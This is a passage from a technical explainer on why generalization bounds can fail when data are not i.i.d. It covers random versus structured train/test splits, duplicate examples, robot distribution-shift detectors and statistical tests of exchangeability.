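| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | 0.14 | 0.09–0.19 |
| Accuracy on unaltered validation pictures | 0.18 | 0.11–0.26 |
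| Calibration error | 0.21 | 0.14–0.28 |
| Random choice | 0.39 | 0.36–0.43 |
| Loss on unaltered validation pictures | 0.44 | 0.30–0.57 |

The best measures did only slightly better than ordinary validation accuracy, and the intervals overlap. The comparison covers 26 groups, many of which share networks, and includes only networks with a very low training loss. Nakai and colleagues had not set that restriction in advance. They do not claim that the ranking of measures would hold for natural shifts or other kinds of network.

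A measure that predicts which networks generalize better is not necessarily a bound on their error. To rank networks, it only has to be higher for the worse ones. Dividing every value by ten preserves the ranking, but a bound divided by ten is no longer guaranteed to be at least as large as the error. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) points out that many measures are bounds with constants or smaller terms left out, while others are only loosely inspired by bounds. A valid bound can also be useless for ranking, for example if it is 100% for every network.

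A measure that predicts well on average may also fail in the next case. Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of training runs with ordinary test data. For every measure, they found at least one kind of change to the training set-up where it always predicted the wrong direction. Some measures, such as those from PAC-Bayes theory, have a version with a complete proof, but the proof covers only new examples from the training distribution. The measures' success on corrupted pictures has been observed only for those corruptions, and a different shift could reverse it.

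## Why do random train/test splits hide these failures, and what do other splits show?

The packer's serial-number classifier makes no mistakes on crates it has seen but mislabels about half of the apples from new crates. Suppose the packer tests it the usual way, by shuffling the 40,000 photographs from 800 crates, training on 36,000 and testing on the other 4,000. Almost every crate then has photographs in both parts. The classifier recognizes the serial numbers and labels all 4,000 test photographs correctly, so the exact bound at δ = 0.05 is below 0.1%.

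The packer could instead hold out 80 whole crates, which also contain 4,000 photographs. Their serial numbers don't appear in the training data, and the classifier errs on about half of the photographs. This is a structured split, which divides the data by source, time or place. Its estimate reflects the error on new crates but is less precise, because it rests on only 80 independent crates. The slack from Hoeffding's inequality is 14 percentage points for 80 crates, compared with 1.9 for 4,000 independent photographs.

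### What shuffling guarantees

The bound from the random split contains no arithmetical error. It limits the error on other photographs from the same pool, and the classifier really does make almost no mistakes on those. The argument works for any fixed pool of examples:

1. Shuffle the pool. Every order is now equally likely, so the shuffled examples are exchangeable, even if the pool is full of copies or comes from several distributions.
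2. Train a classifier on the first part. From here on the classifier is fixed, and the shuffle has favoured none of the remaining examples over the others.
3. Use some of the remaining examples to compute the bound. They are a random draw without replacement from everything left over, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their error rate is likely to fall below the rate for all the leftover examples.

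All the randomness comes from the shuffle, and no step requires anything of the way the packer collected the photographs.

A similar theorem covers bounds computed from training error. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, adapt a classical result of Vapnik's so that it no longer mentions a distribution. Take a pool of l + k examples in two categories and draw l of them for training without replacement, with k at least as large as l. Let h be the VC dimension of the set of classifiers that training can choose from, meaning the largest number of examples that those classifiers can label in every possible way. Then the share of possible draws in which any of the classifiers has error rates on the two parts that differ by more than ε is less than

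9 · (2l)^h / h! · e^(−ε²l/4),

provided that l is greater than 2/ε. For 40,000 training photographs and a VC dimension of 10, this share falls to 5% at an ε of about 10 points. The theorem is a statement about counting. It says that most ways of dividing the pool are fair, and it would be equally true of a pool that somebody had assembled with the worst intentions.

The guarantee applies only to the pool the training examples were drawn from, so neither version of the theorem covers next month's apples, which had no chance of being drawn. Höltgen and Williamson therefore think that researchers who make predictions about people should name the population they mean instead of assuming a "true" distribution. They cite models that predict income from US census data. These models lose accuracy with every year after the one they were trained on and give unpredictable results in other states.

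Bounds tested on random splits almost always hold because random splitting makes the examples used to compute each bound exchangeable with the test examples, even when the original data are not i.i.d. In Kääriäinen and Langford's experiment with random splits, all 248 average bounds were above the average errors, but this result didn't require the original data to be i.i.d. Such an experiment can reveal a mistake in a proof or program, but it can't test the i.i.d. assumption.

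Some data do not allow a useful structured split. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, distinguishes data that researchers sample deliberately from data that a social system produces on its own. Ratings on a film website are of the second kind, because people mostly rate films that they chose to watch or that the site recommended. A recommender system should also predict ratings for films that a user would never have picked. Those ratings do not exist, so no split of the existing data can put them in the test set. Nickel proves that for most of such a system, no error estimate from the test data can be shown to be accurate without strong assumptions about people's tastes, and that reweighting the ratings does not help. This result concerns predictions for every possible pair of a user and a film. Predicting ratings only for films that people do choose is an easier problem.

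### The USPS digits

The US Postal Service (USPS) dataset contains 9,298 handwritten digits from zip codes. Its makers assigned 7,291 to training and 2,007 to testing, so their split can be compared directly with a random one.

With random splits, Kääriäinen and Langford's SVM had an average error of 1.84% and an average test-set bound of 3.17%. In *Comparing Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernels to Radial Basis Function Classifiers*, Schölkopf, Sung and colleagues (1996) also trained an SVM for digit recognition but kept the original train/test split. *An Evaluation of Support Vector Machines as a Pattern Recognition Tool* (2014) gives their error on the USPS test digits as 4.2%, about one percentage point above Kääriäinen and Langford's average bound.

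Chance is an unlikely explanation. A classifier with a true error of 3.17% would make that many mistakes on 2,007 independent digits less than 1% of the time, and one with a true error of 1.84% almost never would. The amount of training data does not explain it either, since the two SVMs were trained on roughly 7,500 and 7,300 digits. Their settings may have differed, though, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. A looser bound would have stayed above the test error. Kääriäinen and Langford's lowest bound for a classifier trained on all the labelled digits was 4.38%.

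The digits behind the 3.17% bound came from the same shuffle as the digits used for training, whether Kääriäinen and Langford split all 9,298 digits or only the 7,291 in the training set. They do not state which they split, but they probably merged the training and test sets. Their file came from the website of the SVM program LIBSVM, and a repository copy of that file, mldata's *View usps (public)*, has 9,298 entries. Their results for satimage, a set of satellite images from the same website, also point to merging. One average error over ten satimage runs is 8.82%. If each run tested 644 images, a tenth of the merged 6,435, then 568 mistakes in total give this figure. If each run tested 443 or 444 images, a tenth of the 4,435 training images, no whole number of mistakes does.

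Freund and Schapire made a better-controlled comparison in *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm* (1996), which predates the bound. They noticed that the USPS training and test sets seemed to come from rather different distributions, and they ran the same methods on the original split and on random splits of the same sizes. They report 9,709 training digits, more than the usual version has. One method, nearest neighbour, gave each test digit the label of the most similar training digit. Another, AdaBoost, combined many weaker classifiers of this kind.

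| Method | Error, random division (%) | Bound from random division (%) | Error, original division (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| AdaBoost | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.4 |

Both bounds are exact binomial bounds for 2,007 test digits at δ = 0.01. They are far below the error on the original test digits, even though the method and the amount of data are the same.

Those test digits are hard for people too. *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (2007) reports two experiments in which people had error rates of 2.5% and 1.51% on them. The data notes in *zip info* call the test set "notoriously" difficult and an error of 2.5% excellent. The 1.84% error of Kääriäinen and Langford's SVM falls between the two human rates, but this doesn't show that the SVM reads digits as well as people do, because the people were tested only on the harder digits.

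Tests of exchangeability reject this dataset in its original order. In *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012), Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues used tests that track a value starting at 1. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that this value ever reaches C is at most 1/C. With the training digits first and the test digits after them, two versions of the test ended at 20 billion and 390 million. After a random shuffle of the same digits, both ended at about 0.01, so shuffling the data before examining them removes the evidence against exchangeability.

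*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) tests for two kinds of change: a shift in the mix of digits, and a change in how digits with the same label look. Evidence for the second kind began rising in the original test part and reached about 10 billion. Evidence for a shift in the mix was much stronger, and Vovk notes that this shift alone could explain the rejection of exchangeability.

The change in the mix of digits cannot explain most of the rise in error, however. According to the counts in *zip info*, the proportions of the ten digits in the two parts are only 3.7 points apart in total variation distance. Each digit makes up at least 7% of the data, so if the overall error is 2.3%, no digit can have an error rate above about a third. If the error rate on each digit stayed the same, a different mix could then raise the overall error by at most 3.7 × 1/3, or about 1.2 points, but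 the nearest-neighbour error rose by 3.4 points. Most of the rise must have come from a change in how the digits look, although the evidence for a change in their mix was stronger. An exchangeability test measures the strength of the evidence for a change, which can be strong even when the change has little effect on error.

Later users of the data can easily miss all this. *Digit Classification* (Saito, 2012) describes a copy split into two halves of 4,649 digits, so its test half cannot be the original test set. The more famous MNIST digits have a similar history. They come from a US government collection in which census workers wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits (*An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier*, 2022). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that the makers of MNIST shuffled the two sources together before splitting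 them again. A classifier trained on MNIST has therefore seen both groups of writers.

### Does a supplied test set always break the bound?

Several other datasets in Kääriäinen and Langford's study also come with a test set chosen by their makers. The last column of this table gives published errors on the supplied test sets for usps and three of the others. The satimage and letter figures come from Freund and Schapire, and the mnist figure comes from a 1999 leaderboard reproduced in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*.

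| Dataset | Algorithm | Error, random splits (%) | Bound, random splits (%) | Error, supplied test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usps | SVM | 1.84 | 3.17 | 4.2 |
| satimage | C4.5 decision tree | 13.20 | 16.50 | 14.8 |
| letter | C4.5 decision tree | 12.50 | 14.29 | 13.8 |
| mnist | SVM | 1.72 | 2.09 | 1.1 |

Of these four bounds, only the one for usps fails. On satimage and letter, the supplied test set gives a higher error than random splits, but the bounds are loose enough to stay above it. The two SVMs for mnist probably had different settings, which would explain the lower error on the supplied test set.

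Fedorova and colleagues also tested Satimage, under the name Statlog Satellite. With the data in their original order, their most sensitive test ended at 1.8 × 10^17, far more evidence against exchangeability than they found for usps. The bound still holds, partly because it has 3.3 points of slack, compared with 1.3 on usps, and the decision tree's error rose by only 1.6 points.

### Splits by cruise, patient and place

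Researchers often discover dependence only when a random split gives a result that is too good. In *Experimental design for bathymetry editing*, Alafate, Freund and colleagues (2020) trained boosted decision trees to find bad depth measurements in maps of the ocean floor. Ships from 17 organizations supplied more than 400 million measurements, and human editors marked each one as good or bad. Performance was measured by the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.9975 on test data from a random split, but much lower on cruises that were not in the training data.

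They traced this to two problems, the first of which they call sequentiality. Bad measurements come in long unbroken stretches, because an instrument fails for a while or an editor deletes a whole section. A random split puts the neighbours of each test measurement in the training set, so the classifier only has to learn where the bad stretches begin and end. It can do this even from shuffled data, because the time of day, latitude and longitude indicate a measurement's position in the sequence. When they instead split the data by whole cruises, or by segments of 100,000 measurements (roughly 2,500 kilometres of travel), the AUROC fell significantly and predicted performance on future cruises better.

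The second problem, diversity, remained after this fix. The share of bad measurements ranged from under 0.01% in one region to 13% in another, and some crews and editors were more careful than others. When the researchers trained a classifier on one region and tested it on another, the AUROC was sometimes 0.5 or lower. Training on all regions together did not solve the problem, since a classifier trained only on the test region always did better, by 0.7% to 6.9%. A split by cruise within one region would have missed the problem because the training and test data would come from the same region.

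Clinical studies can also split their data by record or by person. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, compared the two methods on sensor recordings of people's activities and in a simulation. Splitting randomly by record often greatly overstated a classifier's accuracy on new people. They also reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that almost half had split the data by record, which is appropriate only if the classifier will be used on patients already in its training data.

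The largest published gap may come from maps of forest biomass. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Their random forest predicted biomass from satellite and environmental data. It explained more than half of the variation in biomass in ordinary cross-validation, but almost none when they kept the test areas at a distance from the training areas. Biomass is a number, not a category, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers. The gap was smaller in Young's simulated images, at 2.8 points between the held-out half of an image and new images.

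In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that keeping all test areas far from the training areas makes the task harder than the real one. A mapmaker wants to know the average error over the whole region, and many places in it lie close to a measured plot. Wadoux and colleagues recommend measuring the error at places drawn at random from the whole map. The finite-pool theorem then applies, because the pool is exactly the set of places that the map covers. If the plots cluster in a few accessible areas, a random split of the plots estimates the error in those areas rather than over the whole map.

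### Splits by time, and deliberately hard splits

Many commercial classifiers, such as those that predict whether a customer will repay a loan, learn from past data and are then used on future data. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) presents eight such datasets from industrial applications, split by time. Methods ranked differently than they did with random splits, so a random split can mislead people about which classifier to use as well as about its error. The paper also reports that datasets in common academic benchmarks often lack the dates needed to split them by time.

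Splitting data by a visible property does not guarantee that the parts will differ. Drug researchers often split molecules by scaffold, the rings at their core and the links between them, so that the test molecules have cores that are absent from the training set. *BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) compared such a split with random ones on 41,127 molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV. On a standard test where a low p-value signals that two distributions differ, the scaffold split had a p-value of 0.55 and the random splits averaged 0.60. The scaffold split was therefore hardly different from a random one in simple atomic properties. However, the comparison used one-dimensional histograms, which would not show how the atoms fit together.

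Barnard's own method searches the data for unusual cases and puts them into the test set. On the HIV data, the p-value fell to 0.01. Such a test set is useful for comparing methods on unusual cases, but its error rate is not an estimate for future data, which will also contain ordinary cases, so a bound that falls below it has not failed. Likewise, the error on any structured split is relevant only if the new crates, patients or years in the test set resemble those the classifier will be used on.

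### Duplicates and unseen cases

A random split can also make a classifier look better than it is by testing it on examples it has already seen. Repeated inputs are normal even in i.i.d. data, as when two loan applicants give identical answers on a short form. Ordinary bounds apply to the error on all new examples, including these easy repeats. *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, by Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, instead studies the off-training-set error, which is the probability of a mistake on an input that does not occur in the training data.

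Let p be the probability that the next input already occurs in the training data. Mistakes on unseen inputs are at most as frequent as all mistakes together, and unseen inputs have probability 1 − p, so

off-training-set error ≤ true error / (1 − p).

The two errors also never differ by more than p. Since p is unknown, Roos and colleagues derive an upper limit for it from the number of repeats in the training data. If a small set of inputs had a large share of the probability, a sample would contain many repeats. A sample with few repeats is therefore evidence that p is small. The limit holds for all classifiers at once, however complex, but it does assume i.i.d. data. They calculated it for 17 datasets from the UCI repository, nine of which contained repeated inputs. Six of the results, at 95% confidence, are:

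| Dataset | Examples | Repeats | Limit on p (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 5,000 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 9.6 |
| Page Blocks | 5,473 | 80 | 35.1 |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 65.0 |
| Breast Cancer (Original) | 699 | 236 | 100 |

Without many repeated inputs, a generalization bound also applies to unseen inputs if it is loosened by a few percentage points. With many repeats, the guarantee becomes too loose to be useful, though the error on unseen inputs may still be close to the overall error. In Letter Recognition, at most 2,664 of the 20,000 examples share their input with another example, so the chance that a random test input also appears in the training data is at most about 13%. The decision tree's error of 12.50% could therefore be as high as 14.4% on unseen inputs, just above its bound of 14.29%.

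These counts include only exact repeats. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2020) found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images. Recht and colleagues had earlier estimated about 8% for CIFAR-10, which illustrates how much the figure depends on what counts as a duplicate.

The formula above shows when such duplicates matter. Suppose a classifier labels every duplicated image correctly. If its test error on CIFAR-10 is 5%, its error on the images without duplicates is 5% / 0.967, or 5.2%. The exact bound from 10,000 test images is 5.4%, so it still holds. If a classifier's test error on CIFAR-100 is 20%, its error on the images without duplicates is 20% / 0.9, or 22.2%, and the exact bound of about 20.7% is too low. A few per cent of duplicates lower an accurate classifier's test error only slightly, because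 most of the images have no duplicates. The risk of a bound that is too low is much greater when most test examples have a copy in the training data, as in Hutter's example of a dataset that contains everything three times.

### How common are serious failures?

Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, shows participants their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest and uses a hidden part to decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little sign that participants had adapted their classifiers to the visible part, even after many submissions.

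This is good evidence that reusing a test set does less harm than theory allows, but weaker evidence about the i.i.d. assumption. When the organizers randomly split the test data into the two parts, the scores should agree for the same reason that Kääriäinen and Langford's bounds held. Agreement would be stronger evidence about that assumption in a contest where the hidden part came from a later period or from other sources.

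No audit has taken a random sample of real applications and counted how often a bound falls below the error on new data, so the rate is unknown. Existing audits cover datasets and research practices, and most began because somebody suspected a problem. Almost half of the studies that Saeb and colleagues reviewed used a split that cannot reveal dependence within a person. Their results were not necessarily badly wrong, because random splits and splits by person would give similar error estimates for a classifier that cannot recognize individuals.

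Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets for *TabArena*, a benchmark restricted to tabular tasks where a random split is appropriate, and kept 51. They also excluded datasets that were duplicates, too easy or not really tabular, so the figure does not measure how rare i.i.d. data are. It suggests, though, that data repositories contain many tables that nobody had checked for whether a random split is appropriate. The missing dates that Rubachev and colleagues noticed make such checks harder. If a table does not record when or from whom each row came, researchers cannot construct the split that would expose a failure and can only split the data at random.

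## When test error exceeds the bound, how can one tell that the i.i.d. assumption is to blame?

Suppose the packer, whose bound is 6.2%, checks 2,000 new apples and finds that the classifier got 8.5% of them wrong. The apples may have changed, or the photographs may come from only a few crates. But a test error can also exceed a bound when every example is i.i.d.:

- The bound may have failed by chance, which can happen with probability up to δ.
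- The bound may have held, but the new test set happened to be hard.
- The bound may apply to a randomized classifier, while somebody tested a different one.
- Somebody may have chosen the classifier or the prior using the same data that went into the bound.
- The formula may never have been a bound.

Nobody can rule out bad luck, but we can calculate how likely it is. Records and a few recalculations can usually expose a mistake.

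### Looking for mistakes

To check for most mistakes at once, the packer sets aside a random part of the original photographs before training and uses it for nothing else until the end. Because the split is random, a correctly used bound should almost always hold on these photographs, whether or not the data are i.i.d. If the error there is also well above the bound, the cause is probably a mistake or an unlucky draw. If the error exceeds the bound only on new apples, dependence or a shift is more likely.

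Without such a control, the packer has to check for each mistake separately. One mistake is to compare the weighted vote's error with the earlier PAC-Bayes bound of 6.4%, which applies to a randomized classifier. The guarantee for the corresponding weighted vote is only 12.8%, so an error of 8.5% would not violate it. To avoid this mistake, the packer can run the randomized classifier itself on the new apples.

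If the packer chose among several classifiers by their scores on the 10,000 photographs, the union bound limits how much of the excess error this can explain. Choosing the best of 20 raises the bound from 6.2% to 6.7%, and choosing the best of a million raises it to 7.9%, which is still below 8.5%. The count must include every classifier that the packer might have tried if earlier scores had been different. If somebody chose a PAC-Bayes prior after seeing the data, it is safest to choose a new prior from separate data and recompute the bound.

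The two-standard-error rule mentioned earlier is a common example of a formula that is not a bound. *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation* (Shah and Shanian, 2009) compares this rule with exact binomial limits on 16 datasets. On one dataset, a classifier made no mistakes on 107 test examples, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0%, while the exact limit is 3.3%. On another, four classifiers made no mistakes on 4,062 examples, and the rule again gives 0%, while the exact limit is 0.09%. When the rule gives 0%, a single mistake on new data is enough to exceed it.

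Their comparisons at higher error rates are unreliable because their two-standard-error intervals are far too wide. For a classifier with 5% error on 200 examples, they report an interval from −41% to 51%, but the correct interval is about 2% to 8%. They apparently forgot to divide by the square root of the number of examples.

In tests by Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, an estimated stability bound repeatedly fell below the generalization gap it was meant to bound, and the i.i.d. assumption cannot be to blame. They computed this "KL bound" for half-moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. (KL stands for Kuzborskij and Lampert, who published the underlying theory in 2018, not Kullback and Leibler.) A program draws the examples independently from one distribution, so there is no dependence or shift. The gap was measured in cross-entropy, a loss based on predicted probabilities,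 so we cannot infer from this result how often a similar bound on the error rate would fail.

One can test a bound's formula by computing it for many artificial samples for which the true error is known. A valid bound should fall below the true error in at most a fraction δ of them, apart from chance variation.

### How likely is the excess if the data are i.i.d.?

Let B be the bound and T the error on m new test examples. Suppose all the data are i.i.d. and T exceeds B by more than t. Then at least one of two things has happened:

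1. The true error is above B. The probability of this is at most δ.
2. The test error exceeds the true error by more than t. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−2mt²).

If neither had happened, T would be at most B + t. Adding the two probabilities gives

probability that T > B + t ≤ δ + e^(−2mt²).

We can get a sharper result by replacing the exponential term with the exact binomial probability that a classifier with true error B makes at least the observed number of mistakes. The table shows both versions for the packer's bound of 6.2%, with δ = 0.05 and 2,000 new apples.

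| Test error | Mistakes | Hoeffding term | Exact binomial term | δ + exact term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | 140 | 77% | 8% | 13% |
| 8.5% | 170 | 12% | 0.003% | 5.003% |

A test error of 7.0% is weak evidence against the i.i.d. assumption. A test error of 8.5% practically rules out an unlucky test set, but the bound itself could still have failed by chance, so the total probability of these two chance events stays just above 5%. This total can never fall below δ, however high the test error is.

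A smaller δ allows stronger evidence, as long as the packer fixes δ in advance. At δ = 0.001, the bound is 6.9%, and the total for a test error of 8.5% is about 0.4%.

The packer can also avoid this limit by comparing the two test sets directly, without the bound. The classifier made 500 mistakes on the 10,000 old photographs and 170 on the 2,000 new ones. If all 12,000 were exchangeable, the 670 mistakes would be spread over them at random, and the chance of 170 or more falling among the new ones would be less than one in ten million. This comparison works only if the old photographs played no part in training or choosing the classifier. If the bound was computed from training examples, the packer has to rely on the inequality.

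Even overwhelming evidence against the i.i.d. assumption does not show whether the data are dependent or their distribution has shifted. Suppose the 2,000 new apples came from 40 crates, with a correlation of 0.1 between mistakes in the same crate. A classifier with a true error of 6.2% would then have a test error of 8.5% or more about 4% of the time, compared with three times in 100,000 if the mistakes were independent. The packer can separate the two causes by shuffling whole crates. If the old photographs came from 200 crates, the packer repeatedly picks 40 of the 240 crates at random, labels them "new", and recalculates the difference in error between them and the rest. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of these, a shift is a better explanation than dependence within crates.

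Several datasets together can provide stronger evidence than one. For 30 unrelated datasets with valid bounds at δ = 0.05, we expect at most 1.5 true errors above their bounds, and the chance of five or more is at most about 1.6%. We can't observe true errors, so we have to count test errors that exceed the bound by a margin. If this adds one percentage point to each dataset's probability of being counted, the chance of five or more rises to about 3%. The calculation also requires that the datasets were picked before anyone saw the results, so it doesn't apply to a collection of known failures.

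### Bound violations as an alarm

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses this reasoning to monitor robots. A policy, the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions, takes the place of the classifier. Each example is a whole environment, such as a mug to be picked up or a room full of obstacles, and a loss between 0 and 1 measures how badly the robot did there. If the average loss in new environments is far enough above a PAC-Bayes bound, the robot has probably left the distribution it was trained on.

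An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound would not work here. It limits the average cost of many randomly drawn policies, and a robot in a new room runs only one. Farid and colleagues therefore used a variant that holds for a single policy drawn once after training. It adds to the training cost a slack of

√( (D + ln(2√n/(δ/2)³)) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of training environments and D is the Rényi divergence of order 2 between posterior and prior, which is at least as large as the KL divergence.

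They built two detectors. Both begin with the average cost over m new environments.

- One calculates e^(−2mτ²), where τ is the amount by which this average exceeds the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, this is an upper limit on the p-value, the chance of an average at least this high if the expected cost has not risen. The detector reports a shift if the limit is small enough.
- The other subtracts both the bound and an allowance √(ln(1/δ′)/(2m)) from the average, and reports a shift if the result is positive. If the expected cost has not risen, this happens with probability at most δ + δ′, as in the inequality above.

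Both detectors also use a lower bound on the training cost to recognize environments that are no harder than before. The second detector limits the error rate of that conclusion too. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, the answer is "unknown". Farid and colleagues describe δ + δ′ as the chance that a given alarm is false, but the theorem only limits how often alarms occur when nothing has got worse.

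In the grasping experiment, they trained a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs, with a bound of 10% on its failure rate at δ = 0.01. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, both detectors reported a shift after four bowls in simulation and three with a real arm. A few bowls can be enough when the change is this drastic, since three failures in a row give a p-value of at most e^(−2·3·0.9²), or 0.8%. With mugs from the training distribution, neither detector reported a shift. When they placed mugs over increasingly wide areas, the real arm's detectors reported a shift only for the widest area.

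For a drone that avoids obstacles, they chose the prior using 10,000 simulated environments and the posterior using another 10,000. They then compared their detectors with MSP and MaxLogit, two standard methods that detect unusual network outputs. When they rearranged the obstacles without making flight harder, MSP flagged 100% of the test sets and MaxLogit 98.6%, but their detectors flagged only 0.1%. On a real drone, their detectors also flagged a strong wind from a fan, even though the wind did not appear in the drone's depth images.

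Keeping false alarms so rare makes the detectors less sensitive. With ten flights and δ′ = 0.04, the average cost has to be 40 percentage points above the bound before the second detector reports a shift. Ten real flights through narrower gaps were too few to trigger an alarm. The detectors also need the cost of each trial, so the robot may have to fail several times before they report a shift.

### Tests that use the order of the data

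Other tests examine the data directly and do not need a bound. If the order in which somebody collected the data doesn't matter, examples that are close together in the file should be no more alike than examples far apart. Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller (2023), in *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors*, test this as follows:

1. For each example, find the ten others with the most similar features. For pictures, the features come from a neural network trained earlier.
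2. Record how far apart in the file each example is from its ten neighbours.
3. Compare these distances with the distances between all pairs of examples, using the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions.
4. Shuffle the file 25 times, repeat the comparison each time, and estimate how often a shuffled file gives a difference as large as the real one.

The test was tried on several altered subsets of CIFAR-10, with 50 runs of each. In one, the mix of classes slowly changed. In another, 250 airplane pictures in a row interrupted 2,500 random ones. The p-values were low in almost every run, while for randomly drawn pictures they were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score for each example also shows where in the file the data depart from i.i.d. Very small p-values need caution, because with 25 shuffles, simple counting cannot give a p-value below 1/26, or about 4%, and anything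 smaller depends on a smooth curve fitted to the 25 results.

*A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis*, by Li, Mueller and Yao (2025), uses every pair of examples instead of only the nearest neighbours. For each distance in the file, it adds up the similarity of all pairs no farther apart than that and subtracts the total expected if similarity did not depend on distance. The largest discrepancy is the test statistic, and a simulation with random weights provides the p-value. On artificial i.i.d. data, the test rejected 5.0% to 5.6% of samples at a nominal level of 5%. The table shows its p-values on real data next to those of three more specialized tests.

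| Data | Examples | General test | Change in averages | Change in squares | Dependence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly air pollution in Beijing | 400 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.196 | 0.00 |
| First MNIST training images | 800 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.00 |
| One singular vector per MNIST image | 800 | 0.569 | 0.699 | 0.197 | 0.10 |
| Links between financial institutions | 110 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
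| Emails between researchers | 79 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.07 |

Only the general test rejected the i.i.d. assumption for all four original datasets at the 5% level. The singular vectors in the third row summarize the same 800 MNIST images in the same order, and no test rejected the assumption for them. Li and colleagues conclude that the vectors are i.i.d., but the summary may have removed the features that revealed the violation in the full images. A test can only detect violations that affect the features and the measure of similarity it uses.

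These tests work only if the data are in their original order. If the packer photographs apples from all crates in random order, neighbours in the file are no more alike than distant pairs, however strong the dependence within crates. The nearest-neighbour test also ignores labels, so it would miss a change that affects only them, such as a supermarket's new rule about small marks.

Violations of the i.i.d. assumption are even harder to detect in a dataset from a single source. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a distribution were first picked at random and examples were then drawn i.i.d. from it. If the packer picks one orchard at random each morning, the day's apples form such a sequence, so no test on that day's photographs can reveal that other orchards differ.

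### Betting against exchangeability

Martingale tests examine the examples one at a time and can raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They work like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1:

1. Score how strange each example is, for instance by comparing its distance to the nearest example of its own class with its distance to the nearest example of another class.
2. Calculate the share of examples so far that are at least as strange as the newest one, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, these shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
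3. Before each new share p, choose a bet whose average payoff over uniform values is 1. A bet on strange examples might multiply the capital by 1.5 − p.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a chosen level C. As in the tests on the USPS digits, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/C.

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews the theory. The choice of bets determines what the test can detect. The payoff 1.5 − p is profitable only if the average of p falls. If new examples are a mix of very strange and very ordinary ones, the average may stay at one half and the bet will lose money. Fedorova and colleagues therefore estimate the distribution of past values of p and use it to choose their bets. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) combines straight-line bets with curved ones that can profit from changes in spread.

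He compared the two approaches on a dataset of wines with quality scores, using a procedure from *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) for deciding when to retrain a model. A random forest was trained to predict quality on white wines and then given 1,599 red ones. The strangeness score was the size of the prediction error. In half of the 3,000 runs, the straight-line test raised an alarm at C = 100 within 86 red wines, and the combined test within 83. At C = 1,000,000 the figures were 165 and 141. The alarm was justified, because the model's typical error rose from 0.49 to 0.81 points on the quality scale.

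An alarm does not always mean higher error, even with this score. The gambler can bet in either direction, and would also make money if the predictions suddenly became more accurate.

### Copies in shuffled data

Shuffling does not change how many copies of each item a dataset contains. Hutter uses this to test shuffled data for independence without knowing what the items are. He counts how many items occur exactly once, exactly twice and so on. With i.i.d. data these counts change smoothly, so if some items occur twice by chance, others should occur three or four times.

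Suppose every item in a dataset of n entries occurs exactly twice, so there are 0.5n distinct items. I.i.d. sampling would produce at most about 0.18n items that occur exactly twice, on average. The p-value therefore shrinks roughly like e^(−0.27n), so a few hundred entries are more than enough to reject independence.

The test has no power if all items differ. Hutter proves that in that case, without a known limit on the number of possible items, no test based only on such counts can reject the i.i.d. assumption. The packer's 10,000 photographs from 200 crates would pass because no two are identical, and so would a dataset full of cropped or recompressed copies. Deleting exact duplicates removes the evidence the test relies on, whether or not the remaining items are independent.

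### Classifiers that tell old data from new

One can also train a second classifier to tell the old data from the new, as Recht and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. The packer labels each photograph "old" or "new", trains the second classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If there are equal numbers of old and new photographs and both come from the same distribution, it should be right about half the time. If it is right on 53.1% of 2,000 test photographs, the p-value is about 0.3%.

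Failing to detect a difference proves little, because the power of such a test depends on how good the detector is (*From Imbalance to Evidence*, 2026). A detector that receives only the pictures cannot detect a change in how people label them, so it should be given the labels too.

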